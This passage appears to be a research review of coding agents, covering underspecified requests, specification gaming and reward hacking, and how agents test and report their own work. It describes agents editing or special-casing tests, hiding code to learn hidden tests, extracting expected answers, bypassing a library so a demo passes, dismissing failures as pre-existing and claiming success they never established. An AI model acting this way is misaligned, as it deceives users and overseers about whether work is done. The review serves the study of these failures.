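Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agents can program but lack judgement. In support of this, the same models solved most of the tasks once they had the facts. But the drop exaggerates how bad their judgement is, because the researchers kept only tasks on which guessing almost always fails, and missing one gap is enough to fail a task. An agent that finds each of four gaps with probability 0.6 would find all four only 13 per cent of the time.

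The simulated colleague was also less helpful than the client in the Upwork tasks. It answered a question only if it concerned a planted gap and called everything else irrelevant, whereas the client also answered broad questions. Many of the gaps became apparent only once the agent had started work, so an agent that asks all its questions beforehand will miss a lot. When Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions about the database tasks without looking at the database, the share of gaps it cleared up fell from 61 to 11 per cent.

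The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and went ahead on false beliefs. Opus 4.6 often noticed. In 45 per cent of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. In terms of *r* × *k* × *h*, the GPT models mostly fell short on *r*, and Opus 4.6 often fell short on *k*.

### Would a human developer do better?

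If an agent writes correct code once it is given extra detail, it had the skill to do so, but it may not have done anything wrong the first time. Vijayvargiya and colleagues define an underspecified issue as one that lacks information an expert would need to solve it, so a human developer who got only the summary, and had nobody to ask, should often fail too. An agent can fairly be criticised for overlooking a gap that a competent developer would have noticed, or for noticing it and doing nothing. That is a failure of judgement, whether or not judgement counts as part of an engineer's skill.

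The Upwork records give some idea of how human developers find out what a request left out. On average, 69 per cent of the requirements missing from the client's first request came out in the first quarter of the conversation between client and freelancer. The rest came out later, as Brooks would have expected of clients who learn what they want as the work goes on. The simulated client in the benchmark knew everything from the start, so this part of the job was easier for the agents than for the freelancers. The records show when the freelancers learned each requirement but not how well their programs met it, so they can't show whether the freelancers or the agents are better.

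The evidence is better on why agents ask so few questions. Most programming benchmarks supply complete tasks and check only the final code, so an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that asks. Training that works the same way doesn't reward a model for asking. Trinh and colleagues changed the reward for a smaller model, Qwen3 32B. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that addressed a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and got a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks, it asked better questions and solved more of the tasks it hadn't seen. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

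This fits the wrong-target view quite well. A model that learned to ask from so few examples probably already had most of what it needed, and its earlier training had rewarded something else. But the experiment can't rule out that the extra training taught it a new ability.

### When the requirement is complete and the agent still fails

Adding detail to the request doesn't always fix the result. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or modify other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agent gets a requirement in plain language and, in most tasks, two sample cases to try its work on. Six hidden cases then test the finished agent. They cover parts of the requirement that the samples don't show, but everything they test is in the written requirement.

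The researchers measure *fidelity*, which is how well the product does what the requirement describes:

fidelity = *V* × average of *μ*

*V* is 1 if the product starts, produces usable output and keeps to the rules, and 0 otherwise. *μ* is a grade between 0 and 1 for how well it satisfies the requirement on one case. In practice, any run that crashes or takes too long scores zero, and a language model grades the others out of 100 against a list of points drawn from the requirement. If a PDF translator crashes on three of the six cases and gets 40, 50 and 60 on the others, its score is 25. These are the average scores:

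| Builder | Ten new agents | Ten additions to existing agents |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 2.3 | 0.0 |

In five further tasks, the builders had to improve a working agent. On average, no builder closed more than 5 per cent of the gap to a perfect score.

Missing information can't explain these scores. In eight of DeepSeek V4 Pro's ten additions, the final version still violated a requirement stated in the feedback during development. The scores are low partly because builders worked towards the sample cases. Eleven of the new agents scored 90 or more on those cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. Lack of skill probably contributed too, since 58 per cent of the new agents' hidden runs that the researchers traced failed outright, nearly always with an error or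 a timeout.

The scores are also erratic. GPT-5.6 Sol built one of the additions three times under the same conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5, so it could evidently do the job, but not reliably. The builders didn't include GPT-6 Astra, and the scores don't show what a human developer would achieve with the same requirement and time.

### Examples and written specifications

Asking clarifying questions has the best-measured benefit of any remedy, and part of that benefit is easy to get, since a firmer instruction was enough to make Sonnet 4 ask far more often. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information affect success most and uses the results to train a model to choose its questions.

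A user can also write *acceptance criteria*, which are concrete conditions the software must meet before she accepts it. The secretary could write, "Ada Moss and her husband share an address, and each of them gets a ballot." The sample cases in AgentSWE serve much the same purpose, and Wang and colleagues varied their number on two tasks. Without samples, the PDF translators averaged 0 and the agents that turn documents into slides averaged 4.2. With two samples, they averaged 34.3 and 33.5. With four, they averaged 33.2 and 15.2, though the drop in the slide score could be chance because there were only three builds per condition. A few samples clearly help, but the user still needs to state the requirement itself.

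*Specification-driven development* goes further by having the user and the agent write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before the agent writes any code. According to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), projects in the top third for specification quality spent 11.8 per cent of their commits (saved changes) on fixing bugs, compared with 20.4 per cent in the bottom third. But the projects with better specifications also had about four times as many contributors, so the difference may have other causes.

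Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, note that most evidence for spec-driven development comes from companies that sell tools for it. They interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 projects. Their findings suggest that implementation details may help the agent but make the specification go out of date sooner. The practitioners mostly described checking the code against the specification when they finished a change, but not later.

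In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied one strict version of the method for Claude Code. The user approves every stage, a second agent checks each document for a fixed list of defects, and the agent that writes the code may touch only the files named in its task. The agents completed 288 of the 581 planned tasks block by block. The study had no comparison group, so this result can't show whether the method helped. Almost all of the controls are instructions that the same model has to carry out, so a model that disregards a user's request might disregard them too.

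Writing everything down can also make models more likely to miss individual requirements. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7 per cent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met each of them 85 per cent of the time on average. If its failures were independent, it would meet all 19 only about 5 per cent of the time. Current models can probably handle longer lists, but the researchers' remedy still makes sense. They had a program search for the requirements worth stating and leave out those the model met anyway. This raised Llama 3.3's average score by 3.8 per cent with prompts a little over half as long. The secretary could likewise leave out the requirement that the program mustn't crash and use the space for the rule about couples.

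## When agents write code to pass the tests

A precise request doesn't help the secretary much if a wrong program can pass her tests. Suppose the tennis club carries a motion when more than half of its members vote for it. She asks for a function that takes the number of members and returns the smallest number of votes that is enough. She supplies three tests: the answer should be 6 for 10 members, 13 for 25 and 31 for 60. An agent could write either of these:

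```python
# Version 1
def votes_needed(n):
    return n // 2 + 1

# Version 2
def votes_needed(n):
    return {10: 6, 25: 13, 60: 31}[n]
```

Both versions pass all three tests, but the second only stores the three answers, so it crashes when the club has 84 members. This is *specification gaming*, which means meeting the letter of a specification, test or reward while missing its purpose. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model learns it from a training reward or does it while being trained with one. Many of them call it cheating, though that word suggests more about motives than anyone has observed.

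Storing the answers saves a lot of work when the real solution takes thousands of lines, but it saves none here because the solution is one line long.

### How training strengthens the shortcut

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, both versions earn R = 1. A common way to use such rewards is to let the model attempt the same task several times and compare each attempt with the average:

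advantage = R − average R

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three tasks, and one attempt in ten stores the answers.

| Task | Real solutions | Stored answers | Failures | Average R | Advantage of storing the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
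| Hard | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On the easy task, every attempt earns the same reward, so training changes nothing. On the medium task, training strengthens the shortcut exactly as much as each real solution. On the hard task, only the shortcut earns a reward, and training strengthens it most. The model doesn't have to plan this, because one attempt that happens to find the shortcut is enough to start the process. Real training methods are more complicated. The shortcut also works only if the model can see or guess what the tests check.

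*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects evidence that this happens in practice. OpenAI and Apollo Research tested what o3 does when a grading program and a human's instructions conflict, and found that it increasingly favoured the grader as training went on. OpenAI's models have also written about such shortcuts in their reasoning during training. One wrote, "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

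Training on labelled examples may cause this problem too. Rogero describes image models trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia. They partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

Giving a model good values before it trains on coding tasks may not help much. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes an experiment in which some copies of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, first went through training meant to give them a particular character. All the copies then trained on coding tasks with loopholes, and the character training did not prevent reward hacking.

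### The library that nobody used

Better tests would catch the stored answers, but good tests don't guarantee that the agent builds what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found that two agents built the wrong product in more than half of the runs where they had access to sound tests. Both agents used GitHub's Copilot CLI, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5.

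The agents had to rebuild a table for web pages, with columns that users can sort and resize. The original works with the React framework, and the new version had to work with another framework, Angular. The agents had to deliver it as a *library*, a set of parts that other programmers can use in their own pages, and the written task ruled out a monolithic demo. The React code served as the specification, so there was little room for misunderstanding.

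A suite of 222 tests operated the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column heading and checking the order of the rows. A library has no page of its own to click on, so the tests need a demo page, which should get its behaviour from the library. Each agent did the job three times under each of three conditions:

- *No access.* The agent checked its own work and decided when it had finished. The researchers built demo pages around the libraries afterwards and ran the tests on those.
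- *Access with a caution.* The agent could run the tests as often as it liked. It saw their names and results but not their code, and its instructions told it to treat them as an aid and not as the goal.
- *Access without the caution.* The agent had the same tests, and its instructions told it to stop when they passed and it had covered what the task required.

The researchers then checked whether the library handled four kinds of behaviour: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around by keyboard.

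| Agent | Access to the tests | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs where the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With a caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | With a caution | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without the caution | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

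Without the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries. They wrote their own tests, but these didn't cover clicking and dragging. One agent considered trying its table in a browser but decided its own tests were enough. It missed 33 of the 222 behaviours.

When the agents had the tests, nearly every score was perfect or almost perfect, but in seven of the twelve runs the demo page handled some functions that belonged in the library. In some of these runs, the library contained complete code for sorting but the demo used its own copy, while in others the library had no such code. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, and scored 221.

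This doesn't show up in the score, so Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, they replaced the library's code for resizing columns with code that does nothing, and ran the 29 resizing tests again. All 29 still passed, because the demo never called the library. When they did the same to one of Claude's libraries, only 17 of the 29 passed. They ran the same check on all twelve parts they had identified as unused, and no score changed. A programmer who installed the GPT-5.5 library would have got resizing code that none of the 222 tests had run.

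These results favour the view that agents aim at the wrong goal, because the same models had put sorting and resizing into a library when they had no tests to run. GPT-5.5 also built a real library, which scored 161, in a run where it had access to the tests but never ran them. In another run, it said it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

GPT-5.5 never produced both a proper library and a nearly perfect score in the same run, so doing both may have been too hard for it. Claude did both in four of its six runs with access to the test suite. Those four libraries still lacked the packaging file and unit tests that Claude included in every run without access to the suite. Claude scored higher with the suite, but its runs took 65 to 221 minutes, compared with 17 to 27 minutes without it.

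Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them. They aren't sure whether the agents knew they were delivering the wrong thing. Some of the agents' notes suggest they did, but in several final reports the agents described a complete library that didn't exist, which could mean they hadn't noticed. The experiment shows that this can happen, but one task and three runs per condition are too few to estimate how often.

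### When the tests contradict the request

An agent in that experiment could have satisfied both the tests and the request. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests for existing programming problems so that no program can pass them without violating the specification. In the club's example, a *one-off* change might alter the expected answer for 25 members from 13 to 14. *Conflicting* tests would keep the test that expects 13 and add another that expects 14.

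Agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. Any pass therefore counts as cheating, and nobody has to judge the agent's motives. The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard contest problems, each in both versions.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one-off changes and 54 per cent of those with conflicting tests. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, and o3 on 49 per cent. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off contest problems.

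When a test has a one-off change, an agent might reasonably take the test as better evidence of what the user wants, even though its instructions said otherwise, because tests often include details that a description leaves out. That reasoning doesn't apply to conflicting tests, since no sensible user wants the same call to return both 13 and 14. GPT-5 still passed more than half of the conflicting tests.

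Agents have passed conflicting tests in ways that are hard to attribute to a lack of programming skill. In one task, a test required a single value to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 created a new type of value that counts as equal to any text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counts its calls and gives a different answer on the second one. More often, though, the Claude models edited the tests.

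How often the agent cheated depended heavily on the instructions and on whether it had an alternative to cheating. The table shows the percentage of conflicting tasks on which the model cheated.

| Model and tasks | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, contest problems | Stricter instructions | 92 | 1 |
| o3, contest problems | Stricter instructions | over 85 | 33 |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench | Stricter instructions | 66 | 54 |
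| Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | Stricter instructions | 55 | 50 |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench | Option to stop and call a human | 54 | 9 |
| o3, SWE-bench | Option to stop and call a human | 49 | 12 |

Even the loosest instructions for the contest problems forbade editing the tests. The strict ones also told the agent what to do about a faulty test, but in the main experiment an agent that followed this advice couldn't end the run. The software kept reporting that its submission had failed and asking for another. In the last two rows, the agent could end the run by sending a fixed phrase. Most of GPT-5's cheating then disappeared, so the original 54 per cent partly reflects a set-up in which the agent couldn't stop by reporting that a test was wrong. The option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

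When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access works well against a model that cheats mostly by editing tests, but it doesn't stop an agent from writing special code for each test.

### Newer models on impossible tasks

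Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran similar tasks on newer models. The instructions forbade the cheat, and GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone, cheated in 7 per cent of cases. When the instructions also said that passing the visible tests meant acceptance, it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The added sentence contained no information about programming or how to cheat, so it must have changed what the model worked towards.

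Cheating rose much further, to 94 per cent, among agents that saw another agent's cheat accepted. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw such a cheat. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this. The original benchmark had also been public for some time, so Anthropic could have trained the model on similar tasks.

Evidence about the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 is mixed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) finds that what looked like cheating by this model on one task was probably ordinary engineering, and concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But according to Rogero, the coding company Cursor had another model review 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-bench Pro, and the reviewing model judged that 63 per cent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Retrieved solutions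 make the benchmark score unreliable as a measure of skill. Outside the benchmark, retrieval isn't gaming, because a user whose bug somebody else has already fixed may be happy with a copy of the fix.

### One model, three measures of skill

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported widespread reward hacking in 2025. It varied the instructions for one task, which seems to have involved making a program faster, and Rogero reprints the table of results. With the original wording, o3 reward hacked in 80 per cent of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 per cent, and asking the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended raised it to 95. Telling the model that the result would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so it should take no shortcuts, lowered the rate to 70.

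All these figures are multiples of five, which suggests around 20 attempts per wording, so the differences between wordings may be chance. Still, none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour. Differences in the model or the task may explain the contrast with GPT-5's fall from 92 to 1 per cent. Another possible reason is that METR's wordings only asked o3 not to cheat, while the strict instructions in the other experiment gave the agent something else to do.

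Gaming also makes a model's skill hard to measure. METR summarises skill as a *50 per cent time horizon*. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half of the time on tasks that take a human two hours. The figure doesn't measure how long the model itself runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR calculates the horizon from the model's success rates on more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

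When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same tools. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends on what one does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
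|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It solves five properly, cheats on three and fails two. If the cheats count as failures, its success rate is 50 per cent, so its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is eight hours. If the cheats are left out, it succeeded in 5 of 7 attempts, or 71 per cent. If they count as successes, it succeeded in 8 of 10, or 80 per cent. In the last two cases, its horizon is longer than eight hours.

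The disagreement arises because, when an agent cheats, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the job. In the *a* × *h* model, counting cheats as failures measures *a* × *h*, which here is 0.7 × 0.71 = 0.5. Leaving them out measures *h* only if the agent cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats mostly where it's stuck, the remaining tasks are easier, so the result overstates its skill. Counting cheats as successes measures how often the agent gets the score by any means.

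METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is one reason the interval in the second row is so wide. METR concludes from other benchmarks and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol isn't far ahead of other leading models at software. It adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

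### Do agents game tests because they can't do the work?

The inability view can explain much of this. An agent that can solve a problem has little reason to fake a solution, so agents may game tests only because they lack the skill to write correct code. If so, they should game tests more often on harder tasks and most often on impossible ones.

In some experiments, models cheated more when tasks were harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, all with planted loopholes, at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, loophole use rose with difficulty. *Coding or Cheating?* tested eight models on twenty coding tasks and found that more of them tried to cheat on tasks at the edge of their ability. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents submit several times, with feedback after each failure, also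 raised cheating on conflicting SWE-bench tasks, from 33 to 38 per cent on average.

But they also found that the easier a task was in its original form, the more often models cheated on its impossible version. One possible reason is that cheating also takes skill, since an agent has to find its way around a large code base before it can work out how to fool the tests. A low rate of cheating on very hard tasks may therefore mean only that the agent wasn't able to cheat.

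Agents also game tests on tasks that have an honest solution. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and 57.1 per cent of the judgements on the agents' final solutions found reward hacking. The agents took shortcuts less often with larger datasets, where an honest solution is easier to find, so difficulty seems to matter there too. In the experiment with the Angular library, seven of twelve runs went wrong although both models had shown that they could build a library. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated on only 7 per cent of tasks that had no honest solution. These figures involve different models and definitions of gaming, so they can't show whether it is more common on solvable or unsolvable tasks. They do show that agents sometimes game tests they could have passed honestly, and that having no honest way to pass doesn't always lead them to cheat.

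If gaming came only from a lack of skill, more capable models should do less of it. The evidence that Rogero collects is mixed. Cursor found more gaming in more capable models, except among the GPT models. Zhong and colleagues also found more gaming in more capable models, except among the Claude models. On a third benchmark, more capable models gamed less.

The impossible tasks give the clearest answer. No model can pass them honestly under any instructions, yet GPT-5's cheating rate on the contest problems ranged from 92 per cent to 1 per cent depending on how the instructions were worded. A lack of skill can explain why an agent fails a test, but not why it disguises the failure under one set of instructions and reports the faulty test under another.

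The two explanations may still be connected through training. In the table of advantages above, the shortcut is reinforced most strongly on the hard task, where the model has no real solution. A model that is too weak for many of its training tasks could therefore learn to aim at passing the tests, and keep doing so later on tasks it could solve. This is a guess from a simple calculation, but it would explain why the evidence on difficulty looks mixed.

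It's also unclear whether the models recognise what they are doing. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale, often one that treated the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. In one impossible task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace some outdated names for database settings, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The model complied with the test, explaining that this preserved backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues can't tell whether it made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. In terms of *r* × *k* × *h*, making up an excuse would be a failure of *k*, and misunderstanding the task would be a failure of *r*.

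### What reduces gaming, and what remains

A user can already hide some tests from the agent, stop it from changing the others, and tell it that reporting a faulty test counts as a good result. She should probably not tell it that passing the tests is all that matters. A warning also helps when several agents share their work. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents copied a cheat, but only 18 of 84 did so after an honest agent had pointed out the faulty test.

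Some remedies work less well than expected. An instruction about valid methods reduced reward hacking in *BAITBENCH* by only 6.21 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro reward-hacked 8.3 points more often with the instruction than without it. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats still cheated. Rejecting bad code keeps it out of the product, but other agents can still learn to cheat from it.

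Closing one loophole can also lead agents to look for another. According to Rogero, when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain uses of GitHub, their agents tried other commands to get around the block. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other organisations, apparently to cheat on their own tests.

Changing the training addresses the cause more directly, but it has risks. Developers can have a second model read an agent's written reasoning and flag plans to cheat. If they also penalise the agent in training for writing such plans, it may learn to hide them and keep cheating. For this reason, METR finds it fairly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, and says it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved far less.

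In another method, *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. A model that then exploits a loophole is following its instructions, so training doesn't reward it for ignoring them. Anthropic found that models which learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research, and inoculation prompting reduced this effect. Rogero notes that nobody understands very well why the method works and it has known gaps.

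More capable models haven't solved the problem either. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and, in some tests, didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what it was allowed to do without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

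These faults are broader than gaming a test suite, but they may have a similar cause. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to reduce effort when a task gets difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. A more persistent model will get more done, but if finishing is its target, it may also ignore the user's limits more readily.

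## How agents check and report their own work

A user who doesn't read the code has to judge it by the agent's tests and report, and both can mislead her. The agent may write tests that expect the wrong result, dismiss a failed test, or report a success it never established. Tests that expect the wrong result suggest that the agent misunderstood something. An agent that dismisses a failure or overstates its results often had better information and didn't use it, which is more consistent with aiming at the wrong goal than with lacking skill.

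### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

The agent that wrote the tennis club's mailing list code wrongly assumed that entries with the same address belonged to the same member, and it wrote its test with the same assumption. Even if it had added a couple who shared an address to the test, it would probably have expected one row for both of them, and the test would still have passed.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from AgentSWE's) measured how much an agent's own tests reveal about its code. It gave ten coding agents 73 tasks drawn from the histories of real projects. In each task, the agent builds one feature in two to ten stages, each with a specification of the required behaviour, names and error messages. The agent can run any tests it likes, but it never learns how its code does on the hidden tests.

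The agent's last test run passed in 73.8 per cent of stages. Of those stages, 52.7 per cent then passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 45.2 per cent of the stages where the last run had failed. Some stages are harder than others, so the researchers also compared agents working on the same stage of the same task, which gave 52.9 and 47.9 per cent.

How much a passing test should reassure a user depends on how much more often correct programs pass it than wrong ones do:

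odds after a pass = odds before × (share of correct programs that pass / share of wrong programs that pass)

The odds that code is correct are the chance that it is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong. If half of all programs are correct, the odds are 1. If 95 per cent of correct programs and 20 per cent of wrong ones then pass a test, a pass raises the odds to 4.75, which is an 83 per cent chance that the program is correct. In FeatureArc, 50.4 per cent of all stages passed the hidden tests, so the odds were 1.02. After a passing self-written test the odds were 1.11, so the pass multiplied them by only about 1.1.

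This understates how much testing improves the code. An agent that finds a bug with a test normally fixes it before the last run, so the remaining errors are mostly ones its tests can't detect. Testing may have improved the program a good deal even though passing the last run is weak evidence that the program is correct.

Writing tests that cover more of the specification helps only somewhat. In 68.4 per cent of stages, the agent's tests covered every acceptance criterion, but 45 per cent of those stages still failed the hidden tests. Some failed because of errors left over from earlier stages. To exclude these, Wang, Wu and colleagues looked at 60 stages with no earlier errors where the agent's tests covered every criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, a specification explicitly stated the result the hidden test required. In another 12 the result followed from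 the specifications, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code.

So the agents had the information and still tested for the wrong thing, which supports the inability view. In *r* × *k* × *h*, *r* was too low even though the request included everything important.

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu offers some support for the view that agents aim at the wrong goal. He says everyone he has talked to who cares about testing thinks models write poor tests by default. One of them, the compiler engineer Em Chu, describes the models' standard as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Chu adds that models are very bad at the adversarial thinking that finds bugs, so the complaint is also partly about skill.

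### Failures that agents explain away

Agents in FeatureArc ended 367 stages with a failing test. In 321 of those, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but agents did so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

Many of these explanations may have been right, since nearly half of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. But in the other 298 cases the agent hadn't established that its explanation was right. A programmer who uses Opus 4.6 in Claude Code describes the same habit in an online comment, writing that several times a week the model breaks something and calls the newly failing test a "pre-existing failure", almost always without checking.

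Coding agents routinely do work like running one test on an older version of the code, so a lack of programming skill is a poor explanation for why they dismiss failing tests. Real projects contain tests that fail for unrelated reasons, and training may have rewarded agents for ignoring them. This is a guess, but it would mean that agents are applying a sensible habit too widely.

### Twenty requests and no outside check

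An unnoticed mistake matters more when later work depends on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) uses 280 series of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code as it stood after the previous request. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never sees the results.

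The ten models completed about 95 per cent of the requests when they got them one at a time, but only 51 per cent of the series. A series counted as complete if all the hidden tests passed after the twentieth request. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 66.7 per cent of the series.

Most of that drop is simple arithmetic. If each request succeeds independently with probability 0.95, the chance that all 20 succeed is

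0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

In the experiment, agents got through 39 per cent of the series without a mistake, which is close to this figure. They reached 51 per cent because they sometimes repaired earlier errors, but only 27 per cent of the tests that failed at some point ever passed again.

Cuadron and Gupta also checked whether agents' code is hard to build on even when it is correct. They compared results on the same requests, starting from either the agent's correct code or correct code by the project's developers. The success rate was only about 1 percentage point lower with the agent's code. After an unnoticed mistake, the next request failed 18 percentage points more often, though partly because the requests that followed mistakes were harder. The next section describes how such damage builds up over many changes.

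The agents ran tests before 97 per cent of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3 per cent compared with 8.6 per cent). A passing run preceded 59 per cent of the failed submissions.

In other cases the agent had seen evidence of the fault but ignored it. The researchers examined 300 failed submissions by five models from earlier runs. In at least 43 of them, or about one in seven, the agent's own test output named a test that the submission later failed, and the last mention of that test still showed a failure. The true number may be higher, because agents often print only a summary of their results. The agents claimed success in 79 per cent of the failed submissions and 70 per cent of the accepted ones, so users could not use the claim to judge whether a submission would be accepted.

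Then the researchers told agents that verification had failed, without saying what was wrong. The message contains no programming knowledge, so it is a good way to distinguish missing skill from skill that the agent had but didn't use. It raised the share of newly failing tests that the models repaired during the next request from 8–30 per cent to 28–60 per cent, and average completion of the series rose from 51 to 59 per cent. Simply restarting the agent on the same code didn't help.

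The models evidently had the skill to fix many of their mistakes once they knew something was wrong. But GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 still left more than 40 per cent of their failed requests unfixed after being told eight times, without details, that their work had failed. Telling models once which tests had failed worked about as well as rejecting their work three times without details. Lack of skill better explains the mistakes that remained, although some of the hidden tests may be at fault. Models wrote the specifications from the tests, and a model that labelled the failures suspected that the test was too strict, broken or ambiguous in a third of them.

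### Success that nothing established

An agent can run exactly the tests it was told to run, see them pass, and still be wrong to report a fix. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, studied 118 attempts by two small open models, Qwen3-Coder and Devstral, to repair 31 faults in real software. One fault was in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Programs often hold text back and write it out in batches, and flushing forces out whatever is waiting. In this case, calling `flush` on Django's output object didn't flush the real output underneath. The official test works roughly like this:

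```python
out.write("Working...")
out.flush()
out.write("OK")
assert real_output_was_flushed
```

Qwen changed `write` to flush every time and left `flush` unchanged. The test passes because its first line now causes a flush, and its last line checks only that a flush happened at some point. But calling `flush` still does nothing. The patch also crashes on outputs that can't flush, which worked before. Devstral fixed `flush` and passed the same test.

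Qwen at least had a passing test to cite, but Devstral reported fixing another Django fault when neither of the two requested sets of tests had run. Devstral had used a name that it never imported, in a function that the test program also needs, so the program crashed before reaching the tests. When Gao used the original function just long enough to start the test program, both sets ran and failed. Qwen also prevented the tests for this fault from running in three runs, but it never claimed to have fixed the fault.

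These are case studies of small models, so they can't show how often larger models do this. In a separate experiment, Gao gave models records of test runs and asked what the records established. Of 128 answers, 16 misstated the facts, and 11 stated the facts correctly but claimed more than those facts supported.

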